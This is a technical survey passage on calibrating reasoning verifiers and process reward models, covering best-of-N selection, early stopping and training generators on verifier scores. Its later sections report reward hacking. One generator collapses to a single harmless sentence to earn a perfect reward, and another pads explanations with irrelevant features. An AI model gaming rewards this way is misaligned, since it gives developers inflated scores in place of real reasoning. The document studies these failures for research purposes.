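### Why best-of-N accuracy cannot reveal miscalibration

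The first four rows of the table have the same AUROC because each set of scores is an increasing transformation of the others. If f is strictly increasing, f(sᵢ) > f(sⱼ) exactly when sᵢ > sⱼ, so the trace with the highest score stays the same and best-of-N returns the same verdict for every claim. A verifier with an ECE of 0 and one with an ECE of 0.49 can therefore have the same best-of-N accuracy.

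This doesn't hold for rules that add or average scores. In the earlier example of summed scores, five False traces at 0.40 beat two Conflicting traces at 0.90, but they lose by 0.80 to 1.62 once the scores are squared. Likewise, transforming step scores leaves the order of the solutions unchanged if each solution's score is its lowest step score, but may change it if the score is an average over steps.

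### Telling easy claims from hard ones

A high AUROC can also mislead when it pools traces from different claims. Suppose a test set has 50 easy claims, each with nine correct traces out of ten, and 50 hard claims, each with one correct trace out of ten. A verifier that gives 0.9 to every trace for an easy claim and 0.1 to every trace for a hard one has an AUROC of 0.90, even though its scores don't distinguish correct from incorrect traces for the same claim.

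These scores are perfectly calibrated. Of the 500 correct traces, 450 score 0.9, and of the 500 wrong ones, 450 score 0.1, so the pooled AUROC is 0.81 + ½ × 0.18 = 0.90. But all the traces for a claim get the same score, so the AUROC within each claim is 0.50. Best-of-10 selection would be right on half of the claims, the same as a single trace, whereas a perfect verifier would be right on all.

The within-claim AUROC is the relevant measure for choosing among traces. A researcher calculates it separately for each claim that has both correct and wrong traces, then averages the results. When the labels are based on outcomes, it measures how well the verifier ranks verdicts, not arguments.

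Conversely, if a verifier always scores a claim's correct traces slightly above its wrong ones, but its overall score level varies randomly from claim to claim, best-of-N will work perfectly and a fixed threshold will work badly.

### How far process reward models overestimated success

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested the scores of process reward models as forecasts. For a question q and the steps x₁ to xₜ written so far, they define the success probability as

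p = P(the generator eventually gives the correct answer | q, x₁, …, xₜ).

To estimate the probability that a generator would reach the correct answer from a partial solution, researchers had it write eight solutions to each question, cut each solution off after every step, and had the same generator complete each partial solution eight times. The estimate is the share of completions with the correct answer. The step labels for the Math-Shepherd verifier came from a similar count. The same partial solution has a lower success probability for a weak generator than for a strong one, but the verifier gives it the same score in both cases because its input doesn't identify the generator.

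Eight completions give a noisy estimate of p. If p is 0.5, the estimate's standard error is 0.18, so even a perfect forecast would have an average squared error of about 0.03. These Brier scores also measure error against a fraction rather than against 0 or 1, so they are not comparable with those in the table above.

The main verifier was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Park and colleagues tested with six generators on MATH500 and on 60 harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). ECE ranged from 0.10 to 0.28 on MATH500 and from 0.24 to 0.51 on AIME. To measure overestimation, they used the positive Brier score, which counts an error only when the score is too high:

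Positive Brier = (1/n) Σ max(sᵢ − pᵢ, 0)².

Overestimation accounted for between 71% and 92% of the squared error on MATH500, depending on the generator, and for at least 96% on AIME.

### Correcting the forecasts

The correction retrains a small part of the verifier on 500 further questions, using completions by the generator whose success it should predict. The new version returns three numbers instead of one: estimates of the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. For the percentile β, the loss for a prediction r is

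β max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) max(0, r − p).

With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.09 for a prediction that is 0.1 too high and 0.01 for one that is 0.1 too low. Training therefore lowers this output until the true value should exceed it about nine times in ten.

The table gives results for three of the six generators, using the 50th percentile as the corrected score.

| Problems and generator | Single-trace accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | Positive Brier before | Positive Brier after |
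|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Llama 3.2 1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5 7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.085 | 0.053 |
| MATH500, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.106 | 0.058 |
| AIME, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4% | 0.236 | 0.004 | 0.192 | 0.0005 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5 7B | 8.9% | 0.355 | 0.098 | 0.282 | 0.066 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 7B | 14.1% | 0.508 | 0.069 | 0.402 | 0.034 |

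The correction reduced both measures for all six generators on both sets of problems. The improvement on AIME is more impressive because the 500 extra questions came from the easier MATH collection. The ECE of 0.004 for Llama 3.2 1B is less impressive because that generator almost never solves an AIME problem, so a constant score near zero would do about as well.

A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally appears to get worse after correction for two generators on MATH500. But the variant's printed pre-correction values match ordinary ECE to four decimal places for all six generators on MATH500 and for none on AIME. One column was probably copied by mistake, so the two increases may not be real.

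Park and colleagues also tried three standard methods that adjust each score without using the trace. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. These methods often helped with weak generators on MATH500 but generally failed on AIME.

The example of 200 traces shows one limit of temperature scaling. Turning 0.9 into 0.7 requires dividing the log-odds by 2.6, which also turns 0.3, a score that was already calibrated, into 0.42. Temperature scaling also can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't lower a score of 0.9 to match a success rate of 10%. The other two methods can, but only if the relation between score and success is the same on new problems as on the old ones.

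### Deciding how many traces to sample

Calibration matters when a developer uses the score to decide how much computing to spend. If each trace is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the number of traces needed for a probability C of getting at least one correct trace is

N = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p),

rounded up. With C = 0.99, a success probability of 0.5 calls for seven traces and one of 0.1 calls for 44. If the true value is 0.1 but the verifier's score is 0.95, the formula gives two traces, which include a correct one only 19% of the time.

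Park and colleagues used this formula with a limit of 64 traces, scoring each question before the generator had written anything. With the original verifier, the formula gave an average of 1.04 traces on MATH500, and Llama 3.2 1B solved 22.8% of the problems, compared with 47.6% for best-of-64. With the corrected verifier's 10th percentile, it solved 46.2% using 64% as many traces as best-of-64. Across the six generators, the corrected version used 36% to 77% fewer traces on MATH500 and lost 0.7 to 2.2 points of accuracy. Some of the improvement comes from using a deliberately cautious percentile rather than from calibration.

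An average of 1.04 means that at least 96% of the questions had a score of 0.99 or more. These scores are far too high as forecasts for a generator that solves fewer than a quarter of the problems. However, the Qwen team trained this verifier to find wrong steps, and an empty solution contains none. A valid step should likewise score high even if a weak generator will fail to build on it. Some of the measured overestimation therefore comes from reading a score for step correctness as the probability that the generator will solve the problem, and isn't evidence that the verifier misjudges steps.

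The study also tested ReasonEval-7B, a verifier that was fairly well calibrated before any correction but ranked solutions poorly. When it chose among 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem by DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, its choices were right 53.0% of the time, compared with 67.3% for a single solution. The poorly calibrated Qwen verifier's choices were right 82.4% of the time. Park and colleagues sensibly kept the original Qwen scores for ranking and used the corrected ones only to set the number of traces.

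### When the generator changes

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, divide the error of such a forecast into two parts. Let q₁ be the success probability for the generator that produced the training labels and q₂ the one for the generator now in use. Then

s − q₂ = (s − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

Suppose a verifier gives a partial solution a score of 0.8. The old generator would complete that solution correctly 70% of the time, and the new one would do so 40% of the time. The verifier's own error is 0.1, and the change of generator adds 0.3. More training on labels from the old generator can reduce only the 0.1.

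The verifier BayesianPRM has 20 scoring heads on one shared model. A small network estimates how reliable each head is for a particular partial solution, based on how well the heads predicted success counts in held-out data, and gives more weight to those it rates as more reliable. A second adjustment then multiplies each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score, which favours the lowest scores. If two equally weighted heads give 0.6 and 0.8, the result is 0.604 instead of 0.7. If both give 0.8, the result stays at 0.8, so the second adjustment can't correct an overestimate that all the heads share.

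Qiao and colleagues measured overestimation with the positive Brier score. They took 1,000 partial solutions from each of four sets of questions about images and estimated each one's probability of success from 16 completions. In the table, the underestimation column is the rest of the Brier score. The standard verifier uses the same base model but gives a single ordinary score.

| Generator and verifier | Overestimation | Underestimation | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
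|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, standard | 0.195 | 0.015 | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, BayesianPRM | 0.148 | 0.026 | 0.186 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, standard | 0.222 | 0.027 | 0.226 | 52.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, BayesianPRM | 0.165 | 0.056 | 0.158 | 53.1% |

Overestimation fell by about a quarter with both generators. Underestimation rose, as expected from an adjustment that favours low scores, and it doubled with Qwen3-VL-8B. The adjustment was still worthwhile here because overestimation was much larger to begin with. With a generator stronger than the one used to produce the training labels, the same adjustment could make calibration worse.

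An ECE of 0.16 to 0.19 is still too high to read the scores as probabilities. The correction by Park and colleagues brought ECE below 0.10 in most of their tests, though on different problems. It also requires new completions from every new generator. BayesianPRM doesn't require new completions, but its downward adjustment is a fixed guess about how much worse the new generator will be.

Simply rescaling each solution's score would not change which solution is chosen, so the gain in best-of-16 accuracy must come from BayesianPRM changing the order of some solutions, either by weighting the heads differently or by averaging over steps. It forecasts success better than the standard verifier but judges individual steps only slightly better. On a separate test with human labels for each step, its F1 score was 62.2, compared with 59.8 for the standard verifier.

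### Stopping when one verdict leads

Prakash used verifier scores to decide when to stop generating traces for a claim. The program records the highest score for each verdict so far and calculates the margin

m = (best score of the leading verdict) − (best score of the runner-up).

It stops once it has at least three valid traces and m is at least 0.15. If every trace so far gives the same verdict, there is no runner-up, and it stops after five. Otherwise it continues to a limit of 15. It always returns the verdict with the highest score.

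In the "ObamaCare" example, the best scores were 0.987 for Conflicting and 0.153 for False. The margin is 0.834, so three traces are enough. In the USMCA example, the margin is only about 0.015.

| QuanTemp | Traces per claim | Seconds per claim | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned verifier, all 15 traces | 15.0 | 28.44 | 51.49 | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned verifier, early stopping | 9.2 | 16.50 | 49.41 | 53.3% |
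| DeepSeek-R1 7B, all 15 traces | 15.0 | 22.58 | 41.46 | 47.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, early stopping | 5.1 | 7.18 | 42.79 | 47.4% |

Early stopping cut the time per claim by 42.0% with the fine-tuned verifier, and accuracy fell by 2.4 points. That loss may be partly chance, because each method generated its own traces. When Prakash recalculated the 15-trace result from another run using the same method, macro-F1 was 49.07, 2.4 points below the figure in the table. On ClaimDecomp, early stopping cut the time per claim by 43.7% and got one more of the 200 claims right.

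With DeepSeek-R1 as the verifier, the program stopped after about five traces and saved 68% of the time, although DeepSeek-R1 was much less accurate than the fine-tuned verifier. A margin of 0.15 clearly doesn't represent the same degree of certainty for both verifiers. DeepSeek-R1 writes its score as a number in response to a prompt, while the fine-tuned verifier calculates one from its output layer, so we have no reason to expect their scales to match.

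A fixed margin also treats different parts of one scale inconsistently. Scores of 0.60 and 0.45 trigger the rule, but 0.99 and 0.98 don't, although the odds of the leading verdict are about twice those of the runner-up in both cases. Prakash found an extreme example by removing the limit of 15 traces. For one claim, the margin was 0.0099 after 15 traces and only 0.0003 after 1,827, and the program never met its stopping condition. We would expect this when two verdicts can both reach the top of the scale, because the best score for each can only rise as traces accumulate, so both end up near the maximum and the gap between them closes.

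In the limitations section of the thesis, Prakash acknowledges that early stopping depends on how well the scores reflect the quality of the traces. A verifier that rewards fluent but unsupported justifications, overlooks numerical errors or favours certain labels could lead the system to settle confidently on a wrong verdict. Prakash measures only the final verdicts and doesn't separately test the verifier's calibration or the faithfulness of the reasoning. He suggests calibrating the scores on validation data and letting the system abstain when confidence is too low. The results show that the early stopping rule saves time, but not that a margin of 0.15 means the verdict is settled.

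A threshold can also look safe because it seldom changes an answer. In *Beyond Answer Voting*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a verifier threshold of 0.5 in a system that kept 99% of initially correct answers. They warn against treating this as calibrated accuracy because the system changed few answers.

### A procedure for calibrating a verifier

A developer first has to choose the event whose probability the score should give. It could be that the verdict is correct, that the trace is sound, that a step is valid, or that a particular generator will succeed from a given point. The developer also needs a sample of traces like the ones people will use. If readers see only the trace that best-of-N selects, the sample should consist of selected traces, because picking the highest score tends to pick overestimates. If the event is soundness, the sample should be random. A sample with equal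 numbers of sound and unsound traces would make the scores too low if most of the generator's traces are sound, unless the developer reweights them to their natural proportions.

The next step is to set aside whole claims, some for fitting the correction and others for testing it. If traces for the same claim appear in both groups, the correction can learn which verdict is right for that claim, and the test will then overstate how well it works. As with edited pairs, traces for the same claim are not independent. If the correlation between their labels is 0.8, 3,000 traces (15 for each of 200 claims) provide only about as much information as 246 independent ones.

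The developer can then plot the share of correct traces against the average score in each bin, with a separate line for each verdict. Suppose 200 traces score 0.7 and 140 of them are correct, so a pooled plot shows no error at that score. If 120 of the 150 traces with a False verdict are correct but only 20 of the 50 with a Conflicting verdict are, the score is 10 percentage points too low for False and 30 too high for Conflicting.

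Small gaps in such a plot may be noise. With 100 independent traces in a bin and a true rate of 70%, the margin of error is nine points. Even a perfectly calibrated verifier would have an ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 traces spread evenly over ten bins.

The choice of correction depends on the amount of data. With a few hundred traces, it is safer to fit two constants, a and b, in

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b.

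In the example of 200 traces, a = 0.56 and b = −0.38 change a score of 0.9 to 0.70 and leave 0.3 at 0.30. With thousands of traces, isotonic regression can fit a more complicated curve, but it gives many traces the same score, so the developer should keep the original scores to break ties. Separate corrections for each verdict can remove the gaps in the plot, although they may change which verdict is selected. The Brier score and ECE on the test claims should then be lower. The developer should also report the within-claim AUROC, because a single increasing correction can't improve it.

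Finally, the developer should test the corrected scores on traces from any new generator. Suppose the correction was accurate for a generator whose traces were 50% correct, and the new generator's are 30% correct. If the distribution of scores among correct traces is unchanged, and so is the distribution among wrong ones, the odds that a trace with a given score is correct should shrink by a factor of (0.3/0.7)/(0.5/0.5) ≈ 0.43. A score of 0.7 should then become 0.5.

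A simple check is to sample one trace for each of 200 new claims and compare the average score with the share of correct verdicts. A gap of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the score is meant to be the probability that the reasoning is sound, people also have to label the new traces for soundness, because two generators can reach correct verdicts equally often but differ greatly in how often their arguments are sound.

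## What happens when the score is used for selection and training

Best-of-N returns the trace with the highest score, so it favours both good traces and traces that the verifier overrates. A simple model shows how much of a high score reflects real quality.

### The selection model

Suppose a trace's score is its quality plus an error, where the two are independent and normally distributed. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, and let E be the average height of the best of N scores, in standard deviations above the mean. The quality of the selected trace then averages

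ρ × E

standard deviations above that of an ordinary trace. With ten traces, E is 1.54. If ρ is 0.5, the selected trace is only 0.77 standard deviations better than average.

When the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, the variance of the error is three times the variance of quality. Only a quarter of the selected trace's score advantage therefore comes from higher quality, and the rest comes from error. About one selected trace in five is worse than an average trace.

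| Traces | Top score (E) | Quality of the selected trace if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

More traces always help in this model, but slowly. This verifier would need nearly 600 traces to match a perfect verifier with ten.

A correlation of 0.5 between a verifier's score and the correctness of the answer is realistic. *UniScale* (2026), a paper on dividing computing power between models and samples, reports 0.51 over 105,840 samples from 210 questions. But that figure pools easy and hard questions, and the correlation among samples for the same question could be lower.

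The model also assumes the traces are distinct. In the sample Chungkham drew to train VerifierFC, the ten traces per claim included fewer than five distinct ones on average. With five distinct traces, E falls to 1.16 and the quality gain to 0.58.

Selecting traces by verifier score may not raise the share of sound traces above a certain limit, however many traces there are to choose from. Suppose half of all traces have the correct verdict, and 75% of those are sound, compared with 25% of traces with the wrong verdict. If a verifier's scores depend only on the verdict, always selecting a trace with the correct verdict raises verdict accuracy from 50% to 100%, but raises the share of sound traces only from 50% to 75%.

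### Errors with heavy tails

If errors are normally distributed, quality makes up the same fraction of a high score however high the score is. This changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as errors get larger. An extremely high score is then most likely the result of one extreme error, and is weak evidence of quality.

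*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a version of this for a system that accepts anything scoring above a threshold, assuming that quality and error are independent. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, the average quality of accepted items falls back to the average for all items as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law, the score can even become negatively correlated with the goal.

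Kwa and colleagues then examined two general-purpose reward models, which score how much people would like a response. One model's scores for 16,000 texts by a language model were approximately normal, which suggests light-tailed errors. However, Kwa and colleagues expect that errors in practice are not independent of quality, and they didn't test verifiers of reasoning. Squeezing the scores to between 0 and 1 wouldn't protect best-of-N, because it leaves the order of the traces unchanged.

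Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived a formula for the accuracy of best-of-N that works for any distribution of scores. Sort the scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the share of traces in bin b or below, and c_b the share of traces in bin b that are correct. Then

accuracy = Σ (R_b^N − R_{b−1}^N) c_b.

The expression in brackets is the chance that the highest-scoring of the N traces falls in bin b. As N grows, that trace almost always comes from the top bin, so accuracy approaches the share of traces in the top bin that are correct.

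Suppose half of all traces get low scores, and 30% of those are correct. Another 48% get high scores, and 80% of those are correct. The last 2% get the highest scores because they contain something the verifier overrates, and only half of those are correct. A trace picked at random is correct 54% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of five traces (best-of-5) raises this to 76%, but best-of-10 gives 74% and best-of-100 gives 54%, no better than picking at random. A developer who tested this verifier only with five traces would not see the decline.

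### Accuracy as the number of traces grows

In fact-checking, more traces have helped so far. Chungkham and colleagues tested three, five and ten traces per claim with the variant of their system that generates a single trace for simple claims. The table gives the macro-F1 for each setting.

| Traces | QuanTemp, Llama 3.1 8B | QuanTemp, GPT-4o-mini | ClaimDecomp, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.60 | 47.98 | 37.96 |
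| 5 | 51.49 | 49.26 | 39.64 |
| 10 | 53.91 | 51.00 | 42.44 |

With Llama 3.1 8B on QuanTemp, the gains over a single trace were 5.8, 6.7 and 9.1 points, roughly proportional to the expected top scores of 0.85, 1.16 and 1.54, as the normal model predicts. With GPT-4o-mini, the gains grew faster than the expected top scores, so the fit for Llama may be a coincidence.

A perfect chooser would have reached 72.9 with ten traces from Llama 3.1 8B, so VerifierFC achieved about a third of the possible improvement. Chungkham and colleagues stopped at ten traces because of the cost and found no decline up to that point, at least in the verdicts.

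Studies with larger N mostly cover mathematics, and their results depend heavily on the verifier. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates this effect by keeping the solutions fixed and making the verifier worse, deliberately flipping some of its otherwise correct verdicts. The solutions came from a small model, which wrote 32 for each of 512 GSM8K questions.

| Selection rule | Questions answered correctly |
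|---|---|
| Single solution | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of the verifier's verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

An error rate of 10% does so much damage because wrong solutions far outnumber correct ones on hard questions. If only one of 32 solutions is correct, the verifier accepts it 90% of the time but also accepts about three wrong ones. Choosing at random among the accepted solutions would find the correct one about 27% of the time. With 30% of its verdicts flipped, the verifier did much worse than a majority vote, which needs no verifier.

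Learned verifiers vary just as widely. Iyengar analysed selection among up to 64 Llama 3.1 70B solutions per question, using a score that combines several weaker verifiers. Best-of-N was right on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems but only about 43% of the difficult science questions in GPQA. Selection with a single call to a judging model was right on 46% to 49% of the GPQA questions.

Adding judges doesn't necessarily help, because their mistakes overlap. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight judging models. Using the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of a single call changed accuracy on MATH-500 by only −0.3 to +0.1 points, although it raised accuracy on GPQA by as much as 4.8 points.

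*One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that with 128 traces, ordinary best-of-N was on average more than ten points less accurate than a majority vote weighted by the verifier's scores. A weighted vote is less vulnerable to one badly overrated trace. The verifier in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) was more successful. Choosing among 32 solutions on Countdown, a number puzzle, it was wrong on 3.1% of the puzzles that had both right and wrong solutions, compared with 24.7% for majority voting.

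A verifier may clearly beat majority voting just because it is better than the generator at solving the problem, so a win doesn't prove that it judged the candidates well. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested this with five verifiers on questions about videos. The weakest verifier gained the most from seeing the candidate answers, while some of the weaker ones relied on an answer's position in the list instead of the video. The same concern applies to a fact-checking verifier that recognises false claims without using the justification.

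### Training a generator on the score

Selection only picks from the traces a generator already produces, whereas training changes the generator itself. In the example with three score bins, the overrated 2% of traces win best-of-10 about 18% of the time. If a developer uses the same scores as the training reward, each update makes the overrated traces more common, until they may be nearly all the generator produces. Gao and colleagues called this overoptimisation in 2023, when they found that training too hard on a learned reward eventually lowers performance on the real objective.

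Tiwari and colleagues trained a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the scores of process reward models to see whether this happens with reasoning. The problems came from the 2024 AIME. They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the generator writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training makes solutions with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The final answers did not affect the reward.

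The average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter verifier rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 as the solutions became elaborate, but accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%.

When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B supplied the reward, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical error, so a verifier trained to find wrong steps did not penalise it. This is a failure of the reward more than of the verifier's judgement. Giving zero to any solution without a final answer would block this shortcut, but the generator might find another.

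### How much of the gain was style

Tiwari and colleagues tried to separate the effects of style and content on the Skywork verifier's scores by rewording the trained generator's solutions to 2025 AIME problems. The rewording was meant to preserve the mathematics, so any drop in score should come from the change in wording.

| Solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| Generator before training | 0.246 |
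| Generator after training | 0.641 |
| Generator after training, solutions reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%, so Tiwari and colleagues attribute that share to style.

The remaining 57% of the gain survived rewording, but it isn't necessarily better reasoning. It could include irrelevant calculations, invented assumptions or a more impressive choice of method. Accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero, so there is little reason to think much of it was real improvement.

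The 43% is also uncertain because the experiment didn't reword the original generator's solutions as a control. Rewording lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by an average of 0.02 with Skywork's larger verifier. If the effect was the same here, the share due to style would fall to 38%. Rewording a muddled solution may also make its mistakes easier to detect, in which case the lower score would reflect those mistakes rather than the change in style.

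Still, the drop of 0.169 is far larger than any change from the harmless edits in the earlier paired test. Training may have changed features of style that ordinary rewording doesn't vary. A verifier could therefore pass a paired test on ordinary traces and still reward style once a generator is trained against it. The comparison is imperfect because the paired test used the seven-billion-parameter Skywork model.

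The set-up made failure likely because a 1.5-billion-parameter generator can solve almost none of these problems, which leaves few correct solutions for training to reinforce. If it writes eight solutions to a problem and each has a 3% chance of being correct, all eight are wrong 78% of the time. In those cases, the verifier can only rank wrong solutions against one another. The experiment also covers just two verifiers and doesn't include a run that rewards correct final answers, which would show how much this generator could have learned. It shows that high verifier scores can coexist with useless reasoning, but not that training on them usually leads to this. Separately, Tiwari and colleagues found that text optimised against a verifier can raise the scores of flawed solutions, though some verifiers resisted it.

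### Training with a known true score

It is usually hard to tell whether training has damaged the reasoning, because nobody has labelled the new traces. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task in which a program can score the reasons exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can work out which features are enough to determine each decision.

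The true score is the F1 score for the features an explanation cites, with small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Suppose three features determine a decision and an explanation cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 score is 0.55. The paper calls this score faithfulness, but the score is closer to soundness because it compares the explanation with the rules, not with the generator's own computation.

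Arunkumar and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter generator for 150 steps with the exact score and with several flawed versions of it. The sufficiency verifier checks whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, and the recall verifier checks whether the explanation includes the relevant ones. Neither penalises irrelevant features. Selection error is the chance that a verifier gives the worse of two explanations the higher score, with a tie counted as half an error. The generator's true score before training was 0.731. Where a cell has two values, they are from two runs.

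| Verifier used for training | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Judging model | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Recall | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(The judging model's selection error comes from a different sample of requests, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.)

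With the sufficiency verifier, the generator learned to cite more features. In one run, the average number cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6 out of ten. In the other, the verifier's own score reached 0.940 on new requests while the true score fell to 0.667. A fact-checking verifier could have the same weakness if it rewarded a trace for including the relevant figure without penalising irrelevant ones, because the generator could then quote every number in the passages.

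The verifier that checked only the decision did less damage in training than its selection error suggests. The generator already got almost every decision right, so all the explanations for a request usually received the same reward. GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the generator nothing to learn from. The reasons didn't clearly get worse, but they didn't improve either, while training on the exact score raised the average to 0.871.

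Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact score, as

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal.

In their main experiment, β was 1.81 for verifiers that tend to overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that tend to underrate them. The difference had the same direction when they repeated the experiment with other software and models, but its size is uncertain and β was much smaller. Training on the sufficiency verifier caused a loss of 0.218 in the main experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten repetitions. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking verifiers by risk than for predicting a loss.

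The judging model gave about as good a training signal as the exact score, which is encouraging. But this result comes from one run on a task with only ten possible reasons to cite, and determining whether a passage supports a sentence is much harder.

A better verifier can delay the problem in less artificial tasks too. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained generators on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong verifier. The weak one agreed with a reference panel of models on 76% to 82% of judgements, and the strong one on 92%. The panel's score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps with the weak verifier, but with the strong one it was still rising when training ended at 0.316. Some of the newly rewarded content still did not meet the panel's standard.

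A generator can also improve while exploiting some of the verifier's errors. If a verifier accepts 40% of solutions at first and a tenth of those are wrong, 36% of all solutions are both correct and accepted. If it later accepts 80% and three-tenths of those are wrong, the figure rises to 56%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) formally distinguishes this case from reward hacking, which requires correctness to fall while the verifier's reward rises. A developer who cares about published justifications would have to apply the same test to their soundness.

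### Adversarial training on corrupted steps

One way to make a verifier's score depend more on the reasoning is to train the verifier on mistakes designed to fool it. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other. One copy rewrites correct steps from mathematical solutions to make them wrong, and the other judges whether a step is correct.

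The corrupting model gets +1 if its step is wrong and the verifier accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the verifier rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The verifier gets +1 for a right judgement and −1 for a wrong one. A program labels each new step by comparing it with the original, so the method needs no human step labels beyond the reference solutions. Half of the steps the verifier trains on are correct originals, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the corrupting model.

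The errors became subtler as training went on. In a problem about rolling a die twice, the corrupting model first miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the chance of a 2 for each of the two possible first results (2/6 and 1/6), but averaged them equally to get 1/4. The first results have probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, so the correct weighted average is 2/9.

Juneja and colleagues compared their verifier with others by using each to guide four larger models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 points over ReST-MCTS, the best competing trained verifier, but the 20 pairs of results they list differ by 2.3 points on average. They also used the verifiers' scores as rewards for training Gemma 3 12B with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers.

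| Training reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Correct final answer | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| ReST-MCTS verifier | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Adversarially trained verifier | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

Both verifiers were better rewards than the final answer alone. This suggests that training on step scores can work when the generator can solve many of the problems, even though Tiwari and colleagues observed a collapse. The two studies differ in many other ways, including the verifiers, so the generator's ability may not fully explain the different results.

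These results are about final accuracy, but Juneja and colleagues also tested soundness by comparing the verifiers with human step labels from PRM800K. Their adversarially trained verifier agreed with the labels best. In one example, it rejected a solution that cancelled x − 1 from a fraction and then set x to 1, which amounts to dividing by zero. ReST-MCTS accepted the solution, whose final answer matched the expected one. The adversarially trained verifier still missed some errors of this kind, particularly when a solution applied a theorem without meeting its conditions. For example, it accepted an invalid use of Jensen's inequality that led to a true conclusion.

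### Verifiers that explain their ratings

Another approach is to make the verifier write out its reasons. In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to read two solutions to the same problem, explain what is right or wrong with them, and rate each from 0 to 10. Comparing two solutions can draw attention to where they diverge.

The reward depends only on the ratings and on whether each final answer is correct. A rating v is converted to a probability, 0.1 + 0.08v, and scored with the same logarithmic formula as in ordinary outcome training. The best rating for a solution with a 70% chance of being correct is therefore 7.5, not 7. The accuracy of the explanation doesn't affect the reward, so a verifier could receive full reward for a good rating with a bad explanation.

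When the verifier rejected both of the first two solutions, the system sampled more. Garg and colleagues found that this was more accurate than self-consistency when the limit on solutions was low and about equally accurate when it was high, while using fewer tokens. They also gave the explanations to a model that wrote a new final answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80 on the 2024 AIME and from 0.65 to 0.71 on the 2025 AIME. Each exam has 30 problems, so these gains are about one and two problems, respectively. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy fell by 0.01 on the first exam and rose by 0.02 on the second.

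All of these tests measure final answers. Garg and colleagues also removed the generator's hidden working to save space, so the verifier rates only the written solution. The explanations may well help a person check a rating, but the study doesn't show that they identify the real faults.

### Newer tests of soundness

Some work from 2026 still trains verifiers on answer correctness alone. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to judge its own solutions, labeling each one by whether its answer matches the reference. This may improve the model's answers, but the training target is the same as VerifierFC's.

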